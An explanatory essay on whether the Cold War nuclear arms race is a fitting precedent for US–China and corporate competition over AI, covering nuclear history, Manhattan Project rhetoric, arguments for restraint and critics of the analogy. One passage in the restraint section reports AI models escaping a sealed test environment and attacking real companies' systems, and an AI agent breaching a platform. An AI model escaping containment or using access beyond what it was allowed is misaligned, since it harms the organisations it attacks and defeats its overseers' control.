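# Nuclear weapons as a precedent for races for technological supremacy, and where AI differs

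## The nuclear race in outline, and why it is compared with AI

The nuclear arms race was the competition between the United States and the Soviet Union to develop and stockpile nuclear weapons, from the 1940s to the end of the Cold War. For about a decade, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have cited it as a precedent for the competition among companies and governments to build the most capable AI systems. Whether the nuclear race shows how races for technological supremacy go is a separate question from whether AI fits the pattern. The nuclear race may have been too unusual to generalise from, or it may have been typical of such races while AI is different.

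### The terms

People use "arms race" for at least two things. A technology race is a competition to be first to a new capability, like the wartime American effort to build an atomic bomb before Germany could. In an arms race proper, states build up weapons in response to each other, as Britain and Germany did with battleships before 1914. The Americans and Soviets were in both kinds of race at once. "Technology race" is the safer term for AI. Hatz found in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology, one used across most of the economy, like electricity. They allow that a technology race in AI could include an arms race in its military uses.

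A technological lead is the time or capability by which one competitor is ahead of the next. The United States, for example, was the only country with atomic bombs for about four years. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals and keep them from catching up. No real example exists, but a country would have one if it could disarm every other state in an afternoon and then close every foreign weapons laboratory. The American lead fell short of this because it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb.

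Mutual vulnerability means that each side can destroy the other no matter who strikes first. If two countries each have missile submarines that the other cannot find, one could destroy the other's cities and airfields, but the surviving submarines would then destroy the attacker's cities.

A norm is a shared standard of acceptable conduct, whether or not it is written into law. In a race to the bottom on norms, competitors lower their ethical or safety standards because they expect rivals to gain by doing so. For example, two airlines might each cut maintenance hours against their own engineers' advice, each fearing that the other will do it first and undercut its fares. An airline that skimps on maintenance out of carelessness is also behaving badly, but it is not in such a race, because competition did not cause the lapse. The same is true of a government that does something terrible in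 wartime for reasons unrelated to keeping up with a rival.

### The race, with dates

American scientists set off the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945, in the Trinity test. Less than a month later, the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *The United States' Nuclear Inventory*, 2020). It remains the only country to have used nuclear weapons in a conflict. The American nuclear monopoly ended in August 1949 with the first Soviet test.

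The hydrogen bomb came next. It draws much of its force from fusing light atoms and can be roughly a thousand times as powerful as the first atomic bombs. President Truman ordered work on it in 1950 over the objections of his scientific advisers, and the Americans tested a hydrogen device in November 1952. In 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its yield from fusion, and in November 1955 it tested one with the full two-stage design. Either can be counted as the first Soviet hydrogen bomb. Vaynman and Williams (2005), in a survey for the Carnegie Endowment, count the earlier one and put both countries level by 1953.

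The Soviet Union flew the first intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957, but the United States caught up fast. Gartner's series in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* lists 6 American warheads on intercontinental missiles in 1959 and 1,054 in 1966, when another 1,327 were on submarines.

The first limits date from the same decade. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, opened for signature in 1968. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed their first limits on long-range missiles and missile defences.

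The American stockpile figures in the table are official figures from the Department of Energy. The warhead counts up to 1961 and all the figures for explosive power come from its *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. The later warhead counts come from its *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). A megaton is the explosive power of a million tons of TNT.

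| Year | Event | US warheads | US megatons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | Trinity, Hiroshima, Nagasaki | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1949 | First Soviet atomic test | 170 | 4 |
| 1952 | First American hydrogen device | 841 | 50 |
| 1955 | Soviet two-stage hydrogen bomb | 2,422 | 2,880 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental missile flight | 5,543 | 17,546 |
| 1963 | Partial test ban | 28,133 | 15,977 |
| 1967 | Peak of the American stockpile | 31,255 | 12,786 |
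| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | 29,561 | 11,838 |
| 1972 | First strategic arms limits | 26,516 | 8,532 |
| 1986 | Peak of the world stockpile | 23,317 | 5,415 |

As the two right-hand columns show, the number of American warheads rose a little less than fivefold between 1953 and 1957, while the hydrogen bomb raised their combined explosive power about 240-fold, from 73 megatons to 17,546. Explosive power peaked in 1960, seven years before the number of warheads did. Even one country's arsenal has no single measure of size, so "who was ahead, and by how much" has no single answer.

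The Soviet figures are less certain, since Moscow never published a comparable series. Akarinohon's table *Historical nuclear weapons stockpiles and nuclear tests by country* estimates 5 Soviet warheads in 1950, 1,605 in 1960 and 11,643 in 1970. The 1960 estimate is close to the American count for 1954, and the 1970 estimate to the American count for 1959. These lags of about 6 and 11 years roughly match the National Academies' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997), which puts the American lead in numbers at 6 to 10 years during the build-up. The Soviet Union stayed close to the United States in technology, four years behind on the first bomb, at most three behind on the hydrogen bomb and ahead on the long-range missile, but for the first two decades it trailed much further in warhead numbers.

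World nuclear stockpiles peaked in 1986, fourteen years after the first limits on strategic weapons. *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) puts the mid-1980s total at more than 70,000 warheads, and Discover's *Numbers* puts the Soviet share at around 45,000. Kristensen and Norris point out that arms control agreements have traditionally not required anyone to destroy warheads.

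Secrecy also misled people about the race while it was under way. According to *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013), Washington released the stockpile figures for the early years only in 1993 and those from 1962 onwards in 2010. Gartner's series, which does not use the declassified totals, lists 235 American strategic weapons in 1949, when the whole stockpile was 170. If scholars could be that wrong about the more open of the two countries, judgements made at the time about who was winning deserve some suspicion.

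### How the comparison reached AI

Early writers who compared AI with nuclear weapons worried mostly about the technology itself. Hatz notes that the first studies looked to the 1940s. One of them, by Katja Grace in 2015, examined how the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to keep research on nuclear fission secret before anyone had built a bomb. Writers usually compared the two technologies because both could cause harm on a large scale, have civilian and military uses, and came from scientific breakthroughs.

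The language of national rivalry spread soon after. By late 2017, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, were already describing growing talk of a race. Companies were then competing for a small pool of researchers, and China had announced that it meant to lead the world in AI. In April 2019, an article in Foreign Affairs (2019) called the "AI arms race" a mistaken view of the risks and warned that the perception of a race would lead everyone to rush unsafe systems into use.

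U.S. officials adopted the rhetoric anyway. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory body, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite that recommendation and President Trump's more recent statement, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In July 2025 the Trump administration had titled its AI action plan "Winning the AI Race". *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, likens the plan to the Cold War nuclear build-up, a contest with a single finish line and a single victor.

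Writers draw opposite advice from the nuclear race, depending on whether they have 1945 or 1986 in mind. The commission treated the Manhattan Project as a model to copy. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cites the Cold War competition as a warning, a case in which taking part served each side's short-term interest but left everyone worse off. At a Washington roundtable in February 2026, reported in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), experts agreed that the analogy was "informative and incomplete". Several objected to the habit in Washington of invoking the Manhattan Project when private companies do most of the work on advanced AI.

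### Talking of a race, running one, winning one

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper is still the best tool for sorting these claims, because it separates three dangers that the word "race" covers. The first comes from talking about a race, even if nobody is racing. Such talk encourages what they call a "winner takes all mentality", a phrase that an AI Now Institute essay repeats. It also makes caution look like weakness and makes it harder for researchers in rival countries to cooperate. The second comes from an actual race, in which competitors may cut corners on safety and governance and the risk of conflict is higher. The third is that if somebody wins, even cleanly and peacefully, power may end up concentrated in whichever group holds the technology.

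The distinction matters because there is far better evidence that people talk about a race than that one is happening. In *Against racing to AGI* (July 2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that states were not racing to AGI. Their reasons were that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and developers published the trained parameters of many leading models for anyone to run. They also cited Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding that neither China's public rhetoric nor the available evidence on its investment supports the view that it is racing to AGI. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues similarly wrote that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also co-authored that paper, so the two sources are not fully independent.

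*AI as a Trojan horse race*, a post on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, points out that many developers may be rushing even if rushing isn't the best choice for each of them, even on purely selfish grounds. The excuse that "someone else will do it anyway" works only if rushing is in the developer's interest.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest, though they admit to being unsure of the payoffs, that a state does better to race if its opponent races and to hold back if its opponent holds back. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes, both sides racing and neither side racing, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing is the better choice whatever the other side does, so reassuring a state that its opponent will hold back gives it no reason to hold back too.

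If the sketch is right, talk of a race can start one. This worry runs through a 2026 collection of essays from Cambridge's Bennett School, whose contributors include Lawrence Freedman, a historian of nuclear strategy. As Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* summarises it, the race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies promoted the story in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The companies have an interest in that story, but they may still be right about what China is doing.

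### What an analogy can do when the cases differ

Hatz's review is the most complete survey of the scholarship. It covers 43 works. Hatz searched two bibliographic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, then followed up their reference lists. The review includes only works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. Hatz left out works that didn't engage closely with a nuclear case or theory, and works that made no recommendations. These rules suit a review of lessons learned, but they probably exclude short papers that considered the nuclear case and rejected it as irrelevant. The sample therefore cannot be used to estimate how many scholars think the analogy is good.

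The works fall into four problem areas:

- the early years of a transformative technology, such as the attempts at secrecy before 1945 and the failed American proposal of 1946, the Baruch Plan, to put atomic energy under international control;
- international security and strategy, including races and deterrence (preventing an action by a credible threat of unacceptable cost);
- international institutions and agreements, where the favourite model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear programmes;
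- domestic safety regulation, which borrows from nuclear power stations and has little to do with bombs.

Only the first two are very relevant to races, and even there researchers seldom apply the nuclear case unchanged. Stafford and colleagues (2022), whom Hatz discusses, built a model that combines the security dilemma of nuclear rivals, in which one side's arming for safety makes the other less safe, with features of a patent race, where effort is uncertain and the first to finish gains most. In this model, investment in safety can increase the total risk because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner.

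Hatz's central claim is that an analogy can be useful without a close likeness. Nuclear history supplies concepts, such as mutual assured destruction, which Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) reworked into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Under their version, states would deter one another from seizing dominance by threatening to attack the infrastructure that advanced AI needs. Nuclear history also supplies warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as a scheme to lock in American superiority, and a rival might see a similar offer on AI the same way. Finally, it makes bold proposals about AI respectable to discuss, because serious people once discussed bolder ones about nuclear weapons.

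All of that seems right, but it isn't enough to justify how politicians use the analogy. People can borrow a concept from nuclear strategy without believing that AI competition will go the way the nuclear race did. But anyone who says "we must win, as we won then" or "rivals will come to terms, as they did then" is assuming that it will. Those claims are predictions, so the differences between the two cases bear fully on whether they hold.

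### One race, and possibly a lucky one

Predicting from the nuclear race is also difficult because there was only one, and this would be true even if AI resembled it closely. Hatz reports that two of the reviewed studies raise this problem. Toby Ord observes that history offers no direct counterfactuals, and Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe point to the sample size of one and to possible biases in the historical record.

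The absence of nuclear war is weak evidence about how dangerous the race was. Suppose the chance of nuclear war was the same every year for the forty years after the first Soviet test. If it was 0.1 per cent per year, the superpowers had a 96 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war for the whole period. If it was 3 per cent per year, they still had about a 30 per cent chance. Someone who began by thinking these two rates equally likely should, after seeing forty years without nuclear war, raise the probability of the lower rate from 50 to about 76 per cent. That leaves about 24 per cent on the higher rate, which is far too much to conclude that races between nuclear powers are safe.

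Historians who know the details find it plausible that luck helped prevent nuclear war. Norris compares the American forces, with bombers on constant alert, to a coiled spring, and thinks it very fortunate that the Soviet Union did not copy this posture. He also thinks it was lucky that the Cuban missile crisis happened in 1962, when only the United States had mature nuclear forces, rather than later, when both sides did.

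The nuclear race is a single case, but it contained several smaller races, including those for the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the long-range missile. A pattern that recurs across them is stronger evidence than a single outcome, though not as strong as the number of races suggests, because the same two governments ran nearly all of them and learned from each one. The precedent is also more reliable on how the rivals reasoned than on how things turned out, because luck affected the outcomes more. The world's survival of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962 may have depended on accidents. What officials believed a lead would bring them, or why they set a safety standard aside, is documented and would be just as true if the crisis had ended in war.

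## The case that nuclear weapons are the right precedent

People who accept the nuclear race as a precedent for AI draw different lessons from it. Some think it mattered enormously that the United States got the bomb first, and that the country should now try to win the race in AI. Others put more weight on the limits that two governments later agreed to despite fearing each other, and think that rivals in AI can do the same. Some people hold both views. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who run the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI, have each argued that democracies must stay ahead and that AI needs controls like those on nuclear technology.

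### The calls for a new Manhattan Project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) makes the most official call for an AI version of the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. All twelve commissioners voted for the report. The first of its ten key recommendations is that Congress fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It would also direct the secretary of defence to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in a system that requires suppliers to fill certain government orders before others.

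The commission borrowed the scale and urgency of the Manhattan Project but not its organisation. In the 1940s the Army directed the work and the government owned the results, whereas the commission would pay private companies to go faster. It also left unclear what would count as reaching the goal. It defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", but adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, so a system could meet the first standard without meeting the second.

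The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission gives no argument alongside its recommendation, but in its report's chapter on emerging technologies it says that whichever country secures a lead in key technologies "will tip the balance of power in its favor" and collect the economic benefits for decades. It thinks this is especially true of technologies that reward whoever moves first. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, cited history when he told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. The commission wanted a crash programme even though it judged that the United States was already ahead of China in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. The scientists who first urged Washington to work on an atomic bomb, by contrast, feared that Germany was ahead.

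Axios (2025), introducing an interview with two of the commissioners, described a broad bipartisan desire to outcompete China, while neither the Trump administration nor Congress intended to regulate the industry much. In that political climate, the speed of the Manhattan Project was likely to appeal more than the government control that came with it.

The administration soon took up the comparison. Gibbons (2026), in the War on the Rocks article *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, recalls that in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright, whose department runs the laboratories that grew out of the Manhattan Project, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, which likens a new national AI effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It directs the Energy Department to build a computing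 platform on which AI models trained on the government's scientific data can test hypotheses and automate parts of research. The mission's stated purpose, to speed up science, is narrower than the commission's proposal and has no single moment of victory comparable to the Trinity test.

### Why a democratic lead might be safer

The commission explained why Americans would want to be ahead, but people elsewhere would need another reason to want America ahead. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, offers a detailed one in *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), which covers four areas where AI raises moral questions: the conduct of war, the state's power over its citizens, human genetic engineering, and catastrophic risks such as losing control of AI systems. CNAS thinks the stakes in all four demand cooperation between the superpowers, but it rates the potential for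 cooperation as negligible on state power, low on war and genetics, and medium-low on catastrophic risks.

Critics of arms races usually say that competition lowers standards, so there should be less of it. CNAS puts the danger in near-equality instead. If the United States and an uncooperative China had almost equal capabilities, it argues, the likely result would be a race to the bottom on norms. The remedy is for one side to pull clear. With one premise added from Amodei, the camp's best case runs as follows:

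1. Whoever leads in AI will have great influence over the balance of power and over the norms for using the technology.
2. A lead in AI could last, because AI systems can help to build better AI systems.
3. China will not agree to meaningful limits, and its developers have a weaker safety culture.
4. Two closely matched rivals will lower their standards to keep up with each other, while a country far ahead can set the standards.
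5. The race is already under way, so abstaining would not stop it.

The conclusion is that the United States should extend its lead as far as it can.

CNAS's part of this argument is stronger than the commission's in one respect, because it does not depend on AGI. CNAS doubts that superintelligent systems will ever exist, and its four areas would matter without them. The fourth premise also has some support from outside the camp. Hatz reports that the model by Stafford and colleagues shows particular dangers when competitors are closely matched.

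The argument is weakest where it moves from the benefits of being far ahead to the case for trying to get there. If China responds to an American push by speeding up, the United States could end up in a faster race with the same lead as before. By CNAS's own reasoning, that would be worse than the starting point. CNAS replies, in effect, that there is no better feasible option, so its argument depends heavily on the third premise. It still recommends continued talks on military AI, on AI in nuclear command and, more discreetly, on AI safety.

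CNAS is also more careful with nuclear history than the officials are. It concedes that America's decisive nuclear advantage was very short-lived and that the military contest became a decades-long stalemate. It draws mostly a lesson about prestige from the Cold War. CNAS says the first Soviet satellite and the American moon landing brought no direct military or economic benefit, but each became a focus for the appeal of its country's political system.

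This is why the second premise, about a lasting lead, matters so much. Amodei defended it in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), written after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American developers with a cheap and capable model. He argued that a temporary lead might become durable because AI can eventually speed up the making of AI, and that restrictions on selling advanced chips to China could decide who gets that lead. DeepSeek's success, he wrote, made those restrictions "even more existentially important than they were a week ago" (quoted in ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology). Atomic bombs could not help design better bombs. The camp that wants to win therefore relies on the nuclear precedent to show that being first matters, and on this difference to explain why a lead in AI would last when the American nuclear lead after 1945 did not.

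Amodei maintained this position in a Bloomberg interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), saying that it would be "really bad for America, for the state of democracy in the world" if China were ahead in AI capabilities. Chip controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so his argument serves the company's commercial interest. But he says that Anthropic cut off access to its models in China even though this cost it several hundred million dollars, a significant share of its revenue at the time.

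This camp draws on the Manhattan Project and also on Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 programme for spreading civilian nuclear technology. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority and then share the technology's benefits with countries that support the coalition, an offer he compared to Atoms for Peace. O'Keefe (2024), whom Hatz discusses, turned the idea into "Chips for Peace". Member states would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits widely, and together restrict the supply of essential inputs to states that stayed out. Under this plan, states would seek a lead so that they had something to offer in return for restraint.

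### How China uses the comparison

Chinese leaders have their own nuclear precedent in "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the official shorthand for the programmes that gave China an atomic bomb in 1964, a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and a satellite in 1970. Xi Jinping often holds them up as an example to scientists. When the Politburo met to study AI in April 2025, Xi called for self-reliance and a "new-type whole-nation system", according to the state news agency Xinhua. The phrase refers to an updated form of the state mobilisation behind those earlier programmes. While the American story is about getting there first, the Chinese one is about a poor country that caught up after the Soviet Union withdrew its help. Someone raised on the Chinese story would expect chip controls to delay China but also to make it more determined.

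China presents itself in its diplomacy as a defender of the countries that AI rules might leave behind. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) claims an equal right for every country to develop AI and opposes exclusive groups that obstruct others. This resembles an old complaint that countries with nuclear weapons wrote rules for countries without them. CNAS draws the same parallel, and reports that some developing countries fear strict safety rules would keep them from using AI fully and that China has encouraged this view to America's disadvantage.

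The Chinese versions of the precedent do not fit neatly into either American camp. They support national mobilisation, as the first camp does. They also suggest that China would accept limits on AI only if those limits did not make its weaker position permanent.

### The case for restraint

The most prominent appeals to nuclear control came from the AI industry. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the most advanced AI. This body would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. In a Washington Post article, *Who will control the future of AI?* (2024), Altman again raised the idea but called the IAEA just one potential model. He mainly argued that the world had to choose between a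 democratic and an authoritarian future for AI, and that the United States had to make sure the democratic one prevailed. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable doubted that the IAEA would be a suitable model.

In another Bloomberg programme, *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), Amodei said that he identified with Leó Szilárd and not with J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. He also called for checks and balances. Amodei's job is much closer to Oppenheimer's, but Szilárd's appeal is easy to understand, because he saw the danger before almost anyone and spent years trying to get governments to act on it.

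Szilárd's career gives only partial comfort to someone in Amodei's position. Besides urging his fellow physicists to keep their work secret, he drafted the letter Albert Einstein signed in August 1939, which warned President Roosevelt of "extremely powerful bombs of a new type" and suggested that Germany might be building them. In July 1945 he organised a petition against dropping the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first refused published terms of surrender. According to Hatz, Grace's study of his efforts found that their success was limited or ambiguous at best. Germany turned out to be far from building a bomb, and Einstein later called signing the letter his biggest regret, as War on the Rocks recounts. Szilárd helped start a project whose results he could not control because he feared a rival would get ahead, so his example supports critics of AI companies as much as it supports their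 founders.

Other advocates of restraint start with the companies that build AI. In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, finds it strange that the people who understand AI best are the most frightened of it and are building it anyway, for fear that somebody else will do so first. He cites a recent essay in which Amodei wrote that the most powerful AI may soon stop resembling aeroplanes or cars, which are dangerous but manageable through inspection and engineering standards, and start to resemble nuclear material that could go into a weapon. If so, Daalder argues, governments should treat it as they treat nuclear technology. They do not let private companies build, own or sell nuclear weapons, and they closely supervise civilian nuclear work.

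By September 2026, Amodei was asking for a slower race. *‘Hit the Brakes’* (Conley, 2026) reports that recent cyberattacks by AI models had helped convince him that companies must "slow the pace" at which they improve the models' capabilities. *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (Yeni Şafak, 2026) reports that Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Progressive politicians wanted stronger measures, with Congress and regulators in charge. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

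The best historical argument for ambition of this kind comes from Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe's 2021 study of the years from 1944 to 1951, which Hatz summarises. The physicist Niels Bohr appealed to Churchill and Roosevelt for international control before anyone had tested a bomb. After the war, an American government committee produced the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, and the United States presented a version of it to the United Nations as the Baruch Plan. All of these proposals would have required nations to hand the technology to an international body that controlled the raw materials and had a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. They would normally have seemed naive or extreme, but Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the shock of the bomb and the sense of crisis made them respectable enough that influential people in the only country with atomic weapons seriously considered giving up its monopoly.

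Zaidi and Dafoe do not claim that the proposals nearly succeeded. Support for them faded as the Cold War set in, and sovereignty, secrecy and domestic politics all got in the way. What their history can support is advice about timing. Governments may listen to radical ideas for a few years after a shock, so people who want international control of AI should have workable plans ready beforehand. The restraint camp's whole case can then be put like this:

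1. Advanced AI endangers the country that builds it as well as that country's rivals.
2. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other at least as much as the United States and China do today.
3. They nevertheless agreed to limits that served them both, and remained adversaries while they kept them.
4. A sudden and visible danger makes governments willing to consider measures that they would normally dismiss.

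The conclusion is that governments should seek limits on AI now, without waiting for trust or for somebody to win.

The first premise is stronger for AI than it was for the bomb. American leaders feared the Soviet Union's weapons but did not expect their own to endanger them, except by accident. AI developers already have reason to worry about their own systems. Daalder cites Anthropic's disclosure that its models had escaped a sealed test environment three times and attacked the systems of real companies, as well as an OpenAI agent's breach of the AI platform Hugging Face. A government that believes its own AI could get out of control has a reason to be careful even if its rival is not.

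The evidence for the third and fourth premises comes from different periods, which leaves a gap between them. The radical proposals were made in the 1940s and failed. The limits that the superpowers did accept were far more modest, and began with the partial test ban, eighteen years after Trinity. Neither period gives the camp an example of an ambitious proposal that succeeded. If AI develops as quickly as people in both camps expect, eighteen years may be too long to wait for modest limits.

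### What the two camps share

Both camps think that a lead in AI matters a great deal. The commission clearly does, but the case for restraint also depends on it. If being ahead brought little advantage, governments would have no strong reason to race and treaties would have little to restrain. Amodei can belong to both camps because he holds this belief so firmly. It leads him to support both chip controls against China and an agreed pace among companies that might otherwise feel compelled to rush.

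They also assume that few competitors matter. A crash programme makes sense only if most of the world cannot match it, and an inspectorate is feasible only if there are few enough places to inspect. The sums involved support this assumption. The Federation of American Scientists puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at under $50 billion, presumably in today's money, and current capital investment in AI data centres at over $400 billion. After DeepSeek's breakthrough, Amodei told ChinaTalk that the companies able to train the largest models were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, perhaps Meta and xAI, and now maybe DeepSeek. But he expected several companies to produce models of DeepSeek's existing quality very cheaply. The assumption may therefore hold for the most advanced systems at any moment but not for those a little way behind, and whether that is good enough depends on how dangerous the cheaper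 systems are.

The last common assumption is that states will take charge, or at least that they can. The commission wants Washington to fund the race and direct supplies to it. Altman's inspectorate would need governments to give it authority, and Daalder wants them to treat AI companies as they treat handlers of nuclear material. According to War on the Rocks, Amodei published an essay in June 2026 calling on governments to stop companies from deploying risky models. These are mostly arguments about what governments should do, which nobody had to make in 1945 because the state already owned the bomb.

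### Where they part

The camps differ most over what they fear. The first worries that the wrong country will get the technology, as Szilárd did in 1939. The second thinks the technology is dangerous in anybody's hands, which was closer to Bohr's view. People can believe both, but they have to decide which danger takes priority when a measure such as secrecy reduces one and increases the other. A programme meant to beat China would naturally keep its methods secret, but, as Hatz notes, Zaidi and Dafoe concluded that secrecy can damage an organisation's own deliberations and undermine the trust that cooperation requires.

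They also disagree about the odds. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if the United States is far ahead or if both sides accept limits, 40 per cent in a close race, and 45 per cent if an attempt at agreement fails and uses up part of the lead. If a push to win has an even chance of producing a wide lead and otherwise results in a close race, the risk is 25 per cent. Seeking an agreement is then safer only if the chance of getting one is above about 57 per cent. If the push has just a 10 per cent chance of producing a wide lead, the risk rises to 37 per cent, and seeking an agreement is safer if its chance of success is above about 23 per cent. Two people could therefore agree about every danger and still give opposite advice, because one doubts that China will negotiate and the other doubts that anyone can pull far ahead. The example favours the first camp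 by treating a wide American lead as being as safe as mutual limits, which many advocates of restraint would dispute.

Those who want both a lead and an agreement usually propose getting ahead first and then negotiating from strength, as Amodei does with his coalition of democracies. But the country behind may see any limits the leader proposes as a way to keep it behind, as the Soviet Union did with the Baruch Plan.

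## The case that nuclear weapons are the wrong precedent

People who reject the nuclear race as a precedent for AI give nearly opposite reasons. Some think it makes AI look too much like a weapon. They see AI as a product that businesses everywhere buy, sell and copy, and they think controls designed for bombs will not work on it. Others find the precedent too comforting, because fear of each other made the superpowers cautious and may not do the same for rivals in AI. The first argument would lead a government to study aviation safety instead, while the second would make it more worried about AI than the Cold War comparison had.

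### Controls that fit uranium but not software

Making an atomic bomb takes enriched uranium or plutonium, and training an advanced AI model takes large numbers of specialised chips. Klyman and Piliero (2024) accept this similarity in *AI and the A-bomb*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and add that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. They see no other important similarities.

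Klyman and Piliero's main point is that AI has no equivalent to the line between peaceful and military nuclear technology. A country can run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel, and the United States relies on this in its nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries. But an AI model that helps chemists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Klyman and Piliero somewhat overstate how sharp the nuclear line is, since the centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Still, inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, while no single measurement shows whether an AI model is for peaceful use.

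AI models are also much easier to pass on than nuclear technology. A country that ships reactors and centrifuges abroad will probably attract notice, but a published AI model is a file that anyone can copy. Users can cheaply remove its safeguards by training it a little further on dangerous material. Klyman and Piliero note that many models just one generation behind the best are free to download. By their count, companies built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built two.

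Horowitz and Kahn (2025) generalize the point about inputs in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. They describe the system for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. Chips are the nearest thing AI has to plutonium. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced ones, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Even so, smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced chips into China, Chinese companies have a strong incentive to make their own, and better algorithms can get more out of the same hardware. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that export controls can do little more than delay the spread of advanced AI. If free models slightly behind the best are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, controlling the best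 chips will not control most of the uses that matter.

They also think owners benefit from the two technologies in different ways. Even a crude atomic bomb transforms a country's position in the world, so having one matters more than how good it is. The value of AI rises gradually with its performance, as it did with engines and electricity. A race to build a first bomb therefore has a finishing line, whereas there was no point at which anyone won a race for electricity.

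Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could give its creator a lasting advantage and so make the race all-or-nothing again, although they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. Their argument therefore works well against applying nuclear rules to today's AI, but less well against the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's call for a race to AGI.

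Horowitz and Kahn recommend bodies like the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for a technology that everyone uses, rather than an atomic energy agency for AI. Klyman and Piliero would limit what states do with AI and worry less about who has it. They point out that in 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping pledged not to steal intellectual property by hacking, though neither could stop the other from learning to hack. They also suggest that states could give notice of large AI training runs, as American and Soviet ships had to give notice of dangerous manoeuvres under the Incidents at Sea Agreement.

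That agreement was a product of the Cold War. So was another of their examples, the permissive action link, an electronic lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Klyman and Piliero say the Americans shared this technology with the Soviet Union because each side was safer if the other's weapons had locks. They reject nuclear weapons as a precedent for stopping the spread of AI, but keep much of the precedent for dealings between rivals.

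### Guarding a weapon and releasing a product

In *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project"), a Financial Times column in Arabic translation, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) thinks the comparison makes the present look more dignified than it is. Scientists, soldiers and officials ran the nuclear race, whereas the leading figures in AI are businesspeople with huge conflicts of interest. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of existential risks and called for a regulated pace, people immediately suspected them of wanting rules that would protect their market position.

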